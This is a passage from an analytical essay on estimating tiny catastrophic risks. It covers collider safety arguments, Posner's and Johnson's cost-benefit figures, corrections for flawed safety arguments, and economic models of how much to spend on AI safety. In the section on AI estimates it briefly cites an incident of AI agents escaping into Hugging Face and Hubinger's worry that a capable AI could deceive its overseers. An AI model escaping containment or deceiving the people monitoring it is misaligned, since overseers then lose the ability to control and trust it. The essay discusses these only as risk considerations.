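The argument had a gap, because a cosmic ray hits a stationary target, and whatever it creates flies off at high speed and might pass through the Moon harmlessly. Collider beams meet head-on, so what they create may be slow enough to stay on Earth. Dar and colleagues therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Any strange matter these collisions made would slow down in the galaxy's magnetic fields and end up inside newly forming stars, making them explode. Dar and colleagues used the number of exploding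 stars that astronomers see to calculate that the risk from RHIC was less than 2 in a billion per year.

Tegmark and Bostrom found another gap in the safety argument in 2005, when RHIC had already been running for five years. Even if collisions in space destroyed most planets, any observers would be living on one that survived, so the Earth's survival is poor evidence that collisions are safe. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this with a model of when planets form and put the risk at less than 1 in a trillion per year. Ord and colleagues, who recount this history, point out that the laboratory had relied on a flawed argument for those five years.

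The worry at CERN was that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) might make microscopic black holes. Physicists expected any such black hole to evaporate at once, but nobody had seen one do so. In 2008 Giddings and Mangano published a safety analysis, which argued first that several different theories all predict evaporation. Black holes made by cosmic rays had not harmed the Earth, so one that survived at the LHC could be dangerous only if it quickly lost its electric charge. Known physics suggests that a black hole unable to evaporate would be unable to do this either. Finally, they supposed that stable, neutral black holes do exist. Some kinds would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it. Faster-growing kinds would also form when cosmic rays hit white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop the black holes from escaping. Those stars would then have been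 consumed long ago, but astronomers can see many that are much too old for that.

Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever", but they gave no probability. Mangano once mentioned a figure below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). A probability that low would be negligible under any reasonable method of weighing risks, but no one is reliable enough to be that sure of a long argument in physics.

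### Posner's $600 trillion

The judge Richard Posner, a leading advocate of using economics in law, tried to work out whether RHIC was worth its risk. The law professor Eric Johnson sets out Posner's figures in *The Black Hole Case* (2009). Posner valued the collider's research at $250 million a year, a number he said he had "plucked" out of the air. Over ten years, discounted to present value, that came to $2.1 billion, against $1.7 billion for construction and operation. The collider would therefore have a net benefit of $400 million if it carried no risk.

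Posner then estimated the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, by valuing each of six billion lives at $50,000 and doubling the total to allow for future generations. Discounting reduced this to $500 trillion. He assumed a 1 in 10 million chance of disaster per year, or 1 in a million over ten years, which makes the expected loss $500 million. The collider therefore had an expected net loss of $100 million, and Posner suggested that it might not be worth running.

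Johnson objects that small changes to Posner's numbers reverse the answer. He raised the research benefit to $350 million a year and lowered the value of a life to $35,000, values no more arbitrary than Posner's, and the collider then had a net benefit of $1.1 billion.

Johnson also objects to Posner's value of $50,000 per life. Studies of the extra wages that workers demand for dangerous jobs imply about $5 million. Posner chose the lower figure because he thought people would accept little or no money to bear a minuscule risk. Johnson replies that a death is just as bad however unlikely it was beforehand, and that discounting unlikely deaths only builds people's irrationality into the calculation. At $5 million each, six billion lives are worth $30 quadrillion. If people go on living on Earth for the five billion years before the Sun destroys it, and each year of life is worth $129,000,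 the loss is $3.87 septillion (a 25-digit number). American law would support a figure near zero, because courts generally award nothing for death itself, only for the dead person's suffering and the losses of relatives, and a quick end of the world would cause little suffering and leave no relatives.

Johnson concludes that a court can learn very little from cost-benefit analysis in such a case. His examples do show that nobody should trust the negative sign of Posner's estimate, minus $100 million. But they all use Posner's probability, which is much higher than the physicists' limits. This table gives the expected loss over ten years at each price. The collider is worth running if the loss is less than $400 million.

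| Price of extinction | 1 in 10 million per year (Posner) | 2 in 1 billion per year (Dar and colleagues) | 1 in 1 trillion per year (Tegmark and Bostrom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 trillion | $500 million | $10 million | $5,000 |
| $30 quadrillion | $30 billion | $600 million | $300,000 |
| $3.87 septillion | $3.87 quintillion | $77 quadrillion | $39 trillion |

If the risk of catastrophe is 1 in a trillion per year, the collider easily passes a cost-benefit test whether a life is worth $50,000 or $5 million. It fails only if the calculation includes people who would live over the next billions of years. The analysis is more useful than Johnson allows, because it shows how much the result depends on whether the physicists' limits on the risk are believable.

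Judges are badly placed to decide whether a collider is safe. A federal court in Hawaii dismissed a suit against the LHC in 2008 because it lacked jurisdiction, and no other case has produced a ruling on the danger. Every physicist who could testify has a stake in the outcome. Johnson proposes that courts examine the people and institutions behind a safety argument. A judge who can't follow the physics can still ask how often theories in the field have changed, how carefully the argument's authors worked, and whether anyone with influence wanted a particular answer.

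### When the safety argument might be wrong

Ord and colleagues turn this doubt into a formula. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the safety argument is sound. The catastrophe can happen either when the argument is sound or when it is flawed, and adding the two possibilities gives

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

A safety report supplies only P(*X* | *A*), the risk if its argument is sound. Suppose that is 1 in a billion. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and that the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if it did. Then

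P(*X*) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001)

which is just over 1 in a million, a thousand times the published figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the physicists refined their calculation and cut the 1 in a billion to 1 in a trillion, the total would hardly change.

A possible flaw in the argument matters much less when the estimate is higher, as with the essayist's 2.76%. If an argument puts the risk at 10% and has the same chance of a flaw, the estimate after allowing for that flaw is still about 10%.

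The chance that a scientific argument has a serious flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospitals get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though lives depend on getting them right. The safety argument for RHIC that used exploding stars had about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%, over a million times the risk the argument was meant to establish.

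An estimate can be wrong because of a mistake in the calculation, in the model of the particular situation or in the underlying theory. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one team's software used imperial units and another's expected metric. In 1954 American scientists predicted that a nuclear test called Castle Bravo would yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory could not include heat from radioactivity, which nobody had yet discovered.

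Ord and colleagues counted an LHC disaster as 6.5 billion deaths and supposed that society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15% to stay within that limit. They saw no good basis for assuming that it was, and wanted more analysis by a group that included people from outside physics.

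### How low the remaining risk can go

Defenders of a near-zero estimate have two good replies. They can argue that the danger would be tiny even if the safety argument failed, or offer further arguments that don't depend on that one.

| Chance of a flaw | Risk if there is a flaw | Total risk, if the argument gives 1 in 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | About 2 in 1 billion |
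| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | About 2 in 1 billion |

A flawed argument often has a true conclusion. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the safety argument for RHIC, the upper bound on the risk fell from 2 in a billion per year to 1 in a trillion. Even if Giddings and Mangano were wrong about white dwarfs, a catastrophe would still require the LHC to produce a black hole that failed to evaporate and then grew quickly. Someone who considers each of these steps unlikely for separate reasons can put the risk of catastrophe given a flawed argument well below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues are right that this lower estimate needs its own argument, but such an argument isn't hard to imagine.

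Independent arguments can shrink the risk faster. Suppose the black-hole analysis has three layers of argument, each with a 1 in 100 chance of failing. If the failures are unrelated, the chance that all three fail is 1 in a million. If the risk of catastrophe would then be 1 in 1,000, the possibility of failure adds 1 in a billion to the overall risk. Ord and colleagues praise the analysis for this structure. But the same two physicists wrote all the parts, which share some of the same physics. If there were a 1 in 10,000 chance of one mistake that undermined all three arguments, the added risk would be 1 in 10 million, a hundred times higher. Checks by outsiders can help catch such mistakes, and Ord and colleagues suggest appointing one team to estimate the risk and another to attack the estimate.

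*Probing the Improbable* also applies its formula to itself. If its method corrects a published estimate of 1 in a billion to 1 in a million, someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that the method is wrong should still raise the estimate to about 1 in 10 million, because a 10% chance of 1 in a million is far larger than the published figure.

Asteroid estimates could contain mistakes too, but astronomers keep testing them by predicting where thousands of objects will be and then looking. Three centers separately calculated the 0.004% for 2024 YR4. Nobody can test the collider arguments in the same way, because the event they rule out would happen at most once.

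### What stands behind a near-zero estimate for AI

AI has no equivalent of the asteroid catalog. The closest thing would be a record of incidents such as the escape of OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face, which could show how often smaller failures happen and whether they are becoming more common. Estimating the chance of extinction from that record would be much harder. The chance of a large asteroid impact has looked about the same since 1958, but AI systems change so fast that last year's accident rate may be of little use in predicting next year's. Testing one model before release is a little like tracking one asteroid, since it replaces a general worry with evidence about a particular object. But Hubinger worries that a capable AI system might deceive the people watching it, which an asteroid can't do.

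Near-zero estimates for AI therefore have to rest on arguments, as the collider estimates do, but the arguments for AI are weaker. Physicists could appeal to well-tested theories and to similar collisions that had already occurred countless times in nature. There is no tested theory of how superintelligent AI would behave, and no known natural precedent. The judgements behind the collider limits had much more theory and evidence to support them, even if, as Price fairly replies, all such probabilities rest on rough expert judgement.

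Suppose someone is convinced that a machine could never kill everyone, and puts the risk at 1 in a million if their reasoning is right. If they allow a 5% chance that the reasoning is wrong, and a 2% risk in that case, their overall estimate should be about 0.1%. To keep it near 1 in a million, they would have to be far more certain of their reasoning than the history of safety arguments in physics justifies, or show that the danger would be tiny even if they were wrong.

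People who give near-zero estimates can also rely on several arguments at once. Marcus doubts that even a hostile superintelligence could reach every human being. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly enough for people to stay in control. LeCun thinks that competent engineers can prevent rogue behavior. If each argument had a 10% chance of being wrong and the mistakes were unrelated, all three would fail only 1 time in 1,000. If the risk after that were still 2%, the total would be about 0.002%. But the mistakes are probably related. AI that improved much faster than expected could become too capable for engineers to control, spread before institutions adapted, and find ways to kill people that nobody had considered. A 5% chance of such a surprise would put the total back at about 0.1%, fifty times the figure for unrelated mistakes.

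## Economists' calculations of how much to spend

How much it makes sense to spend on reducing the risk of extinction from AI depends on what survival is worth and how much of the risk the money would remove, as well as on whether the risk is 0.1% or 0.002%. Economists have proposed values for the first two, and some recommend spending several percent of national income every year. Most of these recommendations assume a risk of around 1%, and the recommended amount falls quickly, sometimes to nothing, as the estimate approaches zero.

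### The value of a statistical life

Economists price deaths from AI at the value of a statistical life, as in the dam example. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to eliminate a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year, that value is $10 million.

Researchers estimate what people would pay either by asking them or by observing what they do. American agencies rely mainly on wages, since employers have to pay more for dangerous work such as servicing nuclear reactors, while European agencies tend to use surveys. Shulman and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

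The $10 million figure applies to small risks. Few people would accept that much in exchange for their life or could raise it to save themselves. The studies usually concern changes in risk of around 1 in 10,000, so applying their results to a 1% risk means extrapolating to a risk 100 times larger.

### Jones's simple case

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) openly makes that stretch. At $10 million per life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the roughly $85,000 the American economy produces per person each year. People could spread the payment over time, because the $10 million covers a person's whole remaining life. Over twenty years, it would come to about 6% of gross domestic product (GDP) a year. Jones counts only people alive now.

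He uses the COVID-19 pandemic as a benchmark. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by limiting their activity when they faced a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. He doesn't rely on the comparison, because the pandemic was short and there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

The simple case is a multiplication, so anyone can redo it with their own estimate. The last column shows how much of the risk a $1 billion program would have to remove to be worth its cost to 330 million Americans.

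| Risk of death from AI | Value per person of removing all of it | Share of GDP per year, over 20 years | Value to all Americans | Share of the risk that $1 billion must remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100,000 | 5.9% | $33 trillion | 0.003% |
| 0.1% | $10,000 | 0.59% | $3.3 trillion | 0.03% |
| 0.01% | $1,000 | 0.06% | $330 billion | 0.3% |
| 0.0001% | $10 | 0.0006% | $3.3 billion | 30% |

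Spending 1% of GDP a year for twenty years would cost each person $17,000. On these figures, someone who puts the risk below 0.17% can't justify that spending even if it would eliminate the risk. But at a risk of 0.01%, a $1 billion program is still worthwhile if it removes about 0.3% of the risk. At one in a million, the same program would have to remove almost a third of the risk, which is hard to believe of any single program, but a $10 million program would only have to remove 0.3%. Counting everyone in the world, at the same value per life, would make the risk reduction each program needs about 25 times smaller.

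### Jones's full model

Jones then asks how much to spend when money can remove only part of the risk. In his model the danger comes once, at the end of ten years, and until then people choose what share of their income to give up. If they spend a total of *X* years' GDP, the remaining risk is

δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^*X*]

where δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that money could ever remove, and ξ is the fraction of that removable part that one full year's GDP would eliminate. Jones sets δ₀ at 1% and both φ and ξ at one half. A whole year's output would therefore cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and no sum could get it below 0.5%. These are assumptions, since nobody has measured how well such spending works.

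With these values, the best choice in the model is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Halving the initial risk brings the share down to 8.3%. If spending could remove only a fifth of the risk, the share would be 5.9%. The best share can also fall when spending is more effective, because reducing the risk takes less money. If spending a year's GDP eliminated 80% of the removable risk, the best share would be 12.5%.

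Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different values. He drew the risk evenly from 0% to 2%, the share of it that spending could remove from none to all, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. Giving some weight to future people raised the average to 18.4%, and letting the risk range up to 10% raised it to 20.7%. The best level was zero in 15.0% and 12.8% of those runs, respectively. Only one run in twenty used a risk below 0.1%, so these averages are of little use to someone with a near-zero estimate.

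For someone who puts the risk near zero, the optimal spending in Jones's model is usually nothing. Jones gives the example of a 0.1% risk, and solving his equation with the other values unchanged shows that optimal spending is zero below a risk of about 0.24%. This result follows from how he assumes spending reduces risk. If annual American GDP is about $28 trillion, the first $1 billion removes only about 0.001% of the risk. That assumption leaves out cheap, unusually effective measures, so one could still be worth funding.

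The recommended shares also look too high by Jones's own valuation of life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. That is more than the $100,000 that removing the entire risk would be worth, and it removes only a third of the risk. The model apparently compares the value of surviving with one year of spending instead of ten. Counting all ten years has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. The best share would then be 15.8% for a risk of 10%, and the cut-off would rise to about 2.4%, so at a risk of 1% it would be best to spend nothing. The simple case doesn't have this problem, because it only gives the value of removing the risk, not a budget.

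A result from computer security gives a rough ceiling for such budgets. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes Gordon and Loeb's 2002 finding that, under broad assumptions about how spending reduces the chance of a breach, the best investment never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. The same limit holds for Jones's curve if people are risk-neutral. If spending can remove half of a 1% risk, the avoidable expected loss is $50,000 per person, so the ceiling is about $18,000 over the decade, or 2% of GDP a year.

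*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) makes a different objection, that work like Jones's assumes misaligned superintelligence would harm people. A reader who doubts this assumption can use the same method with a lower estimate of the risk.

### Whether to build it at all

*The Economics of p(doom)* considers whether people should develop transformative AI, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than they can. An imaginary planner who cares about everyone's well-being compares two futures. Without the technology, consumption grows by 1.75% a year. With it, AI takes over the main decisions and consumption grows by 30% a year, but there is a chance *p* that everyone dies at the moment of takeover. If *W*₀ is total well-being without the technology and *W*₁ is total well-being with a safe version of it, building it is worthwhile when

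*p* < 1 − *W*₀/*W*₁

In the baseline, which discounts future well-being by 3% a year, the highest acceptable risk is 0.28%. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% exceeds that limit, while development could go ahead under LeCun's reported estimate of less than 0.01%.

The threshold depends heavily on the parameter θ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. At θ = 1, utility is logarithmic, as in the house-insurance example.

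| θ | Highest acceptable one-off risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 (baseline) | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

When θ is above 1, utility can't rise above a ceiling, however much people consume. People close to the ceiling gain very little from faster growth and could lose everything by dying, so they should accept almost no risk. How close they are depends on how far their consumption exceeds the minimum needed to stay alive. The published thresholds imply that present consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum, which seems far too high. If it were 100 times the minimum, the baseline threshold would be about 6% under the same formula.

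The comparison also leaves out the possibility that AI will lengthen lives. Jones found in earlier work that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI reduces deaths from other causes, because people could then gain years of life as well as income. *The Economics of p(doom)* replies that transformative AI could also increase other dangers, for example by designing pathogens.

### Paying for complete safety

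If nobody can stop the technology, the planner can still pay to make it safe. For this case, *The Economics of p(doom)* uses θ = 1, which gives lower payments than its baseline would. To avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever. The paper concludes that the planner would pay at least 10% of consumption even for estimates as low as LeCun's.

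The paper calculates that last figure by assuming that AI has already taken over, with a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance of extinction fifty years later. Together these come to almost 2%, about 200 times the 0.01% ceiling attributed to LeCun. The paper reaches 0.01% elsewhere by assuming that a takeover is very unlikely, but it doesn't include that low probability when it calculates the payment.

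All these payments are also for complete safety, which no real program offers. The table shows what the planner would pay to remove only a tenth of the danger, assuming logarithmic utility, 30% growth and a 3% discount rate.

| Danger | Yearly payment to remove all of it | Yearly payment to remove a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% at takeover | 87.5% of consumption | 18.7% |
| 1% at takeover and 1% fifty years later | 24.9% | 2.8% |
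| 0.01% at takeover | 0.2% | 0.02% |

Under the paper's least favorable growth and discount rates, the payment for the middle row is 12% of consumption, and removing a tenth of the danger would be worth 1.3%. If the true risk were 0.01%, the planner would pay about 0.02% of consumption to reduce it by a tenth. With world output at $100 trillion a year, the annual payment would be somewhat less than $20 billion, which is plenty to fund a research program but far too little to pay for a long halt to AI development.

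### Weitzman's dismal theorem

These models treat extinction as a single loss of known size. Many catastrophes would instead leave survivors with much less than they have now, and nobody knows how much less. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman published what he called a dismal theorem about such cases, using climate change as his example. He showed that when the probability of outcomes falls too slowly as they get worse, which statisticians call a fat-tailed distribution, the expected loss can have no upper limit and ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives no usable answer.

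For example, if present consumption is 1 and utility is −1/*c*, where *c* is consumption (the case θ = 2), a fall to a tenth of present consumption lowers utility by 9 units, a fall to a hundredth lowers it by 99, and a fall to a thousandth lowers it by 999.

| Consumption falls to | Chance, if it falls slowly | Expected loss | Chance, if it falls quickly | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.009 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.009 |
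| 1/100 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0099 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00099 |
| 1/1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00999 | 1 in 10 million | 0.0001 |

When the chances fall slowly, each further row adds about 0.01 to the expected loss, which grows without limit as the table continues. When they fall quickly, the expected loss settles at about 0.01. The chance of a disaster at least as bad as the first row is about 1 in 900 in the slow case and 1 in 990 in the quick one. Someone could therefore correctly call both chances near zero, even though the expected loss is finite only in the quick case.

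Weitzman thought fat tails were likely whenever people learn about a danger from limited data, because such data contain few extreme events. He recognized that nobody would pay an unlimited amount to avoid a danger, so he capped the loss with a parameter resembling the value of a statistical life, but the resulting amount depends heavily on that cap.

William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on the economics of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. As consumption approaches zero, the probability of ever lower levels has to fall slowly, and the value of an extra dollar has to rise without limit. If either condition fails, the expected loss can be finite and economists can still compare costs with benefits. Nordhaus also pointed out that society can learn and change course before the worst happens.

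Nordhaus is right about Jones's calculation, because Jones caps each person's loss at about 180 years of consumption and multiplies it by a probability that can be arbitrarily small. Weitzman's warning has more force for someone whose near-zero estimate covers only extinction. They still have to judge how quickly the probability of harm falls as its severity rises from an ordinary accident to extinction, and they can't work that out from a single p(doom).

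### Whether people alive today have reason enough

Shulman and Thornley argue that saving the lives of people now alive is reason enough for governments to spend much more on preventing extinction than they do. Many arguments for such spending appeal instead to the vast number of people who might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley object that this reasoning would justify extreme sacrifices that voters would never accept.

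In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley consider a package of American measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, costing less than $400 billion over a decade. They judge that it would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so each American's risk of death would fall by at least 0.055 percentage points, saving 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, that is worth $1.27 trillion. If the benefit comes only after ten years, discounting at 7% a year reduces its value to $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans alive today.

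Shulman and Thornley chose cautious values at each step. With less cautious values (a 0.5-point reduction, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefit would be more than 20 times the cost. But the size of the reduction is a judgement. They ask readers to picture all the worlds that fit the present evidence, and suggest that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. That is plausible if the combined danger is about 1.85% a decade, their starting figure, because the package would then remove about a twentieth of it. It still assumes that spending is roughly eleven times as effective as in Jones's model.

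AI accounts for up to $10 billion of the cost, and pandemics for most of the rest. Someone who dismisses AI risk can therefore still support nearly all of the package, especially as Shulman and Thornley argue that the pandemic measures would pay for themselves by preventing outbreaks like COVID-19. The AI spending has to be justified separately. Under their cautious values, $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

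| Chance of an AI catastrophe this decade | Share of it that $10 billion must remove |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.15% |
| 0.1% | 1.5% |
| 0.01% | 15% |
| 0.0001% | More than all of it |

The requirement at 0.01% falls to about 6% with their less cautious values for a life and for discounting. Their claim that present interests are enough is therefore convincing if the estimated risk from AI is 0.1%, debatable at 0.01% and wrong at one in a million, unless the work has other benefits.

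### Several catastrophes at once

The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in 2015 that a society facing several catastrophes can't always decide which to avert by considering each one separately. Even if averting each catastrophe would be worth its cost by itself, averting all of them may be a mistake, and the best ones to avert are not always those with the highest ratio of benefit to cost.

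Suppose society faces five unrelated catastrophes. It would give up 20% of its consumption forever to avert any one of them, and averting each costs 15%, so each passes an ordinary cost-benefit test on its own. But five payments of 15%, one after another, would leave people with only 44% of their original consumption, and each payment would hurt more than the last because people would already be poorer.

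Martin and Pindyck's model adds the benefits of projects and multiplies their costs. When θ = 2, a willingness to pay *w* counts as a benefit of *w*/(1 − *w*), and a cost τ multiplies the burden by 1/(1 − τ). The best set of projects maximizes (1 + total benefit)/(total burden).

| Catastrophes averted | Value (averting none = 1) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.063 |
| 2 | 1.084 |
| 3 | 1.075 |
| 4 | 1.044 |
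| 5 | 0.998 |

If averting each of the five catastrophes is worth 20% of consumption and costs 15%, society should avert two of them, and averting all five would be slightly worse than averting none. If the benefits and costs were a hundred times smaller, at 0.2% and 0.15% of consumption, society should avert all five.

The result is a serious problem for anyone who wants to spend 15.8% of GDP on AI safety, because pandemics and nuclear weapons could justify similarly large spending. It hardly affects Shulman and Thornley's package, which would cost about 0.14% of American GDP a year. Someone with a near-zero estimate of AI catastrophe who supports only modest programs can usually judge each program on its own.

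### What developers spend now

Actual spending is far below any of the large recommendations. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites estimates that the world spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, and that about 400 people were working on alignment in 2022. Both figures are out of date, and the best recent figures cover only one company.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate, based on rough labels for each job, that about 6% of its research computing power went to safety during one week of 2026. The company spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter, and at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of the year went to purposes other than serving paying customers. If nearly all of that share was research, safety computing costs very roughly $1 billion a year,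 excluding salaries. The true figure may be lower, because some of that spending covered free use and internal work.

That is much more than the $50 million of 2020, but little compared with what the AI industry spends. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 were about $9.7 billion, and reports that OpenAI's president expected his company to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as the year before. One percent of American GDP would be about $280 billion a year.

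Jones's simple case shows how high the risk of extinction must be for spending $1 billion a year to be worthwhile for its effect on that risk alone. Over ten years, the spending would cost $10 billion. If it removed 1% of the risk, Americans would break even at a risk of about 0.03%. If it removed all of the risk, they would break even at 3 in a million. Someone who puts the risk at 0.01% could therefore support the present effort if they thought it removed at least 3% of the risk, but could support a tenfold increase only if they thought the larger sum removed 30%. A company may also fund the same research because unreliable products lose customers.

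Some have proposed fixed shares instead of calculating a budget. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence, over four years, though it later disbanded the team responsible for the work. In 2024 Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Six AI and chip companies joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It commits them to monitoring and outside audits but, as Gan points out, sets no amount of computing power for safety research.

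### When to spend, and who gives something up

Newer models cover when developers should do safety research and what they should give up for it. In Gan's model, an AI company divides its computing power between making its systems more capable, making them safer and serving customers. At full speed, the shares are 50%, 5% and 45%, and the company takes 18 months to get from automated programming to AI that outperforms top experts. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers every later risk by the same proportion.

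Gan then lets a regulator withhold about two months' worth of the services customers would normally receive in that period. If the company uses the freed computing power to keep safety work at a constant 14.8% of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. If it does most of the safety work early, starting at more than a third of its computing power, the chance falls to 51%. Early work is better because it protects against all the danger still to come, and because customers lose less while the models are weaker and computing power is scarcer.

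| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | Chance with early safety work |
|---|---|
| 75% | 51% |
| 25% | 14% |
| 10% | 5.3% |
| 5% | 2.6% |

At the lower starting risks, the work removes about half the risk. Nothing in the model changes that proportion for smaller risks, so a starting risk of 0.01% would fall to about 0.005%. Customers would give up the same services in every case. At $10 million per life, halving a 0.01% risk is worth about $160 billion to Americans, and halving a one-in-a-million risk is worth $1.6 billion. The model measures services by an index instead of in dollars, so it can't show whether losing two months of services would cost more than these amounts.

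The halving is also an assumption, because Gan set the productivity of safety research to match the judgement of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that a stricter safety regime would cut a 75% risk to 40%. In Jones's baseline, by contrast, even unlimited spending could only halve the risk. The two models' assumptions about the effectiveness of safety work differ by far more than most people's risk estimates would need to change to reverse a decision about funding it.

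Safety research could instead take computing power from capability research, which would slow progress. The delay would give researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability, but people would also live longer with systems that are already dangerous. In Gan's model, slowing down in this way makes catastrophe more likely if researchers learn nothing useful from safety work. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reach a related conclusion in a 2026 model that Gan discusses, where faster development can lower total risk if standing still is also dangerous.

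The better source of computing power for extra safety work depends on how much customers would gain if capability research finished earlier. If they could immediately use the computing power it freed, a delay would hurt them more, and the power for safety work should usually come from customer service. But when capability research takes more than about 64% of a company's computing power, it becomes the better source, because trimming such a large share causes little delay. Anthropic's accounts suggest that it may be past that point. If so, Gan concludes, extra safety work should come out of capability research, and a supporter with a low risk estimate could ask for it without asking customers to accept less service now.

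## The one percent doctrine and Pascal's mugging: when the argument proves too much

Economists recommend spending less on AI safety as the estimated risk falls, because their models multiply the size of a loss by its probability. After September 11, 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney proposed skipping that multiplication for a nuclear threat and responding as if it were certain. Philosophers have worried about a different mistake, in which someone does multiply but imagines a loss so large that it outweighs any improbability. Critics of AI safety work accuse its supporters of both mistakes.

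### Cheney's 1%

About a month before the September 11 attacks, Osama bin Laden and his deputy met a Pakistani nuclear scientist, Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, in Kandahar. When Vice President Dick Cheney heard about the meeting in November, his advisers began speculating about the chance that Mahmood had offered to help al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon. Cheney interrupted them to say that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response". The journalist Ron Suskind reported the remark in *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), and the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron quotes it in a review for the London Review of Books.

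Mueller and Stewart's example of a nuclear explosion costing $5 trillion shows how much difference this makes, if an extra $75 billion a year in counterterrorism spending removes 45% of the risk.

| Yearly chance of the explosion | Expected savings per year | Net of the $75 billion cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $22.5 billion | −$52.5 billion |
| 100% | $2.25 trillion | +$2.175 trillion |

An official who treats the 1% as a certainty would pay up to a hundred times what the protection is worth.

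Cheney was right that officials who wait for proof of a nuclear plot may wait too long, but they can act early without pretending to be certain. A 1% chance of losing $5 trillion is an expected loss of $50 billion, which easily justifies questioning the scientists and watching their contacts. Cheney's rule changes the decision only when the response is so expensive or dangerous that a 1% chance would not justify it.

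The rule can also require contradictory actions. If an invasion had a 1% chance of setting off a nuclear war, officials would have to treat that war as certain too, and would be obliged both to invade and not to invade. They can avoid the contradiction only by applying the rule to some dangers and not others. Bertram (2008), in *The one per cent doctrine*, points out that the US government did apply it selectively, since it never responded to climate change as if the worst outcome were certain.

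### The link to Iraq

The evidence linking Cheney's rule to the invasion of Iraq in March 2003 is indirect, though people often blame the rule for the war. Cheney stated it 16 months earlier, when he was talking about Pakistani scientists and al-Qaeda. Waldron uses the war to illustrate the rule but cites no document in which officials applied it to Iraq. He thinks some officials lied about being sure that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction, and wanted the war for other reasons. Others sincerely thought he might have them, but Waldron doubts many would have put the chance as low as 1%. He suggests they might have said one in five or one in three. Someone who thought the chance was that high could argue for war without Cheney's rule.

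The Iraq war is better evidence of what happens when people ignore the harm that acting can do. Iraq turned out to have no such weapons. Writing in 2008, Waldron put the Iraqi dead in the tens or hundreds of thousands, and noted that the occupation left the United States unable to use force against similar threats elsewhere. Even if the chance that Iraq had the weapons was one in five, policymakers should have weighed those harms and considered the less harmful option of letting inspectors continue their work.

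### What the counterterrorism money had to prevent

Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, repeated their analysis on the slightly more generous assumption that the extra $75 billion a year halved the risk. They put the cost of an attack like the Boston Marathon bombing at about $500 million. To break even, the spending would have to prevent 150 such attacks a year, out of 300 that would otherwise happen. In the twelve years after September 11, only 54 cases of Islamist plots or attacks in the United States came to light, with 19 Americans killed in total.

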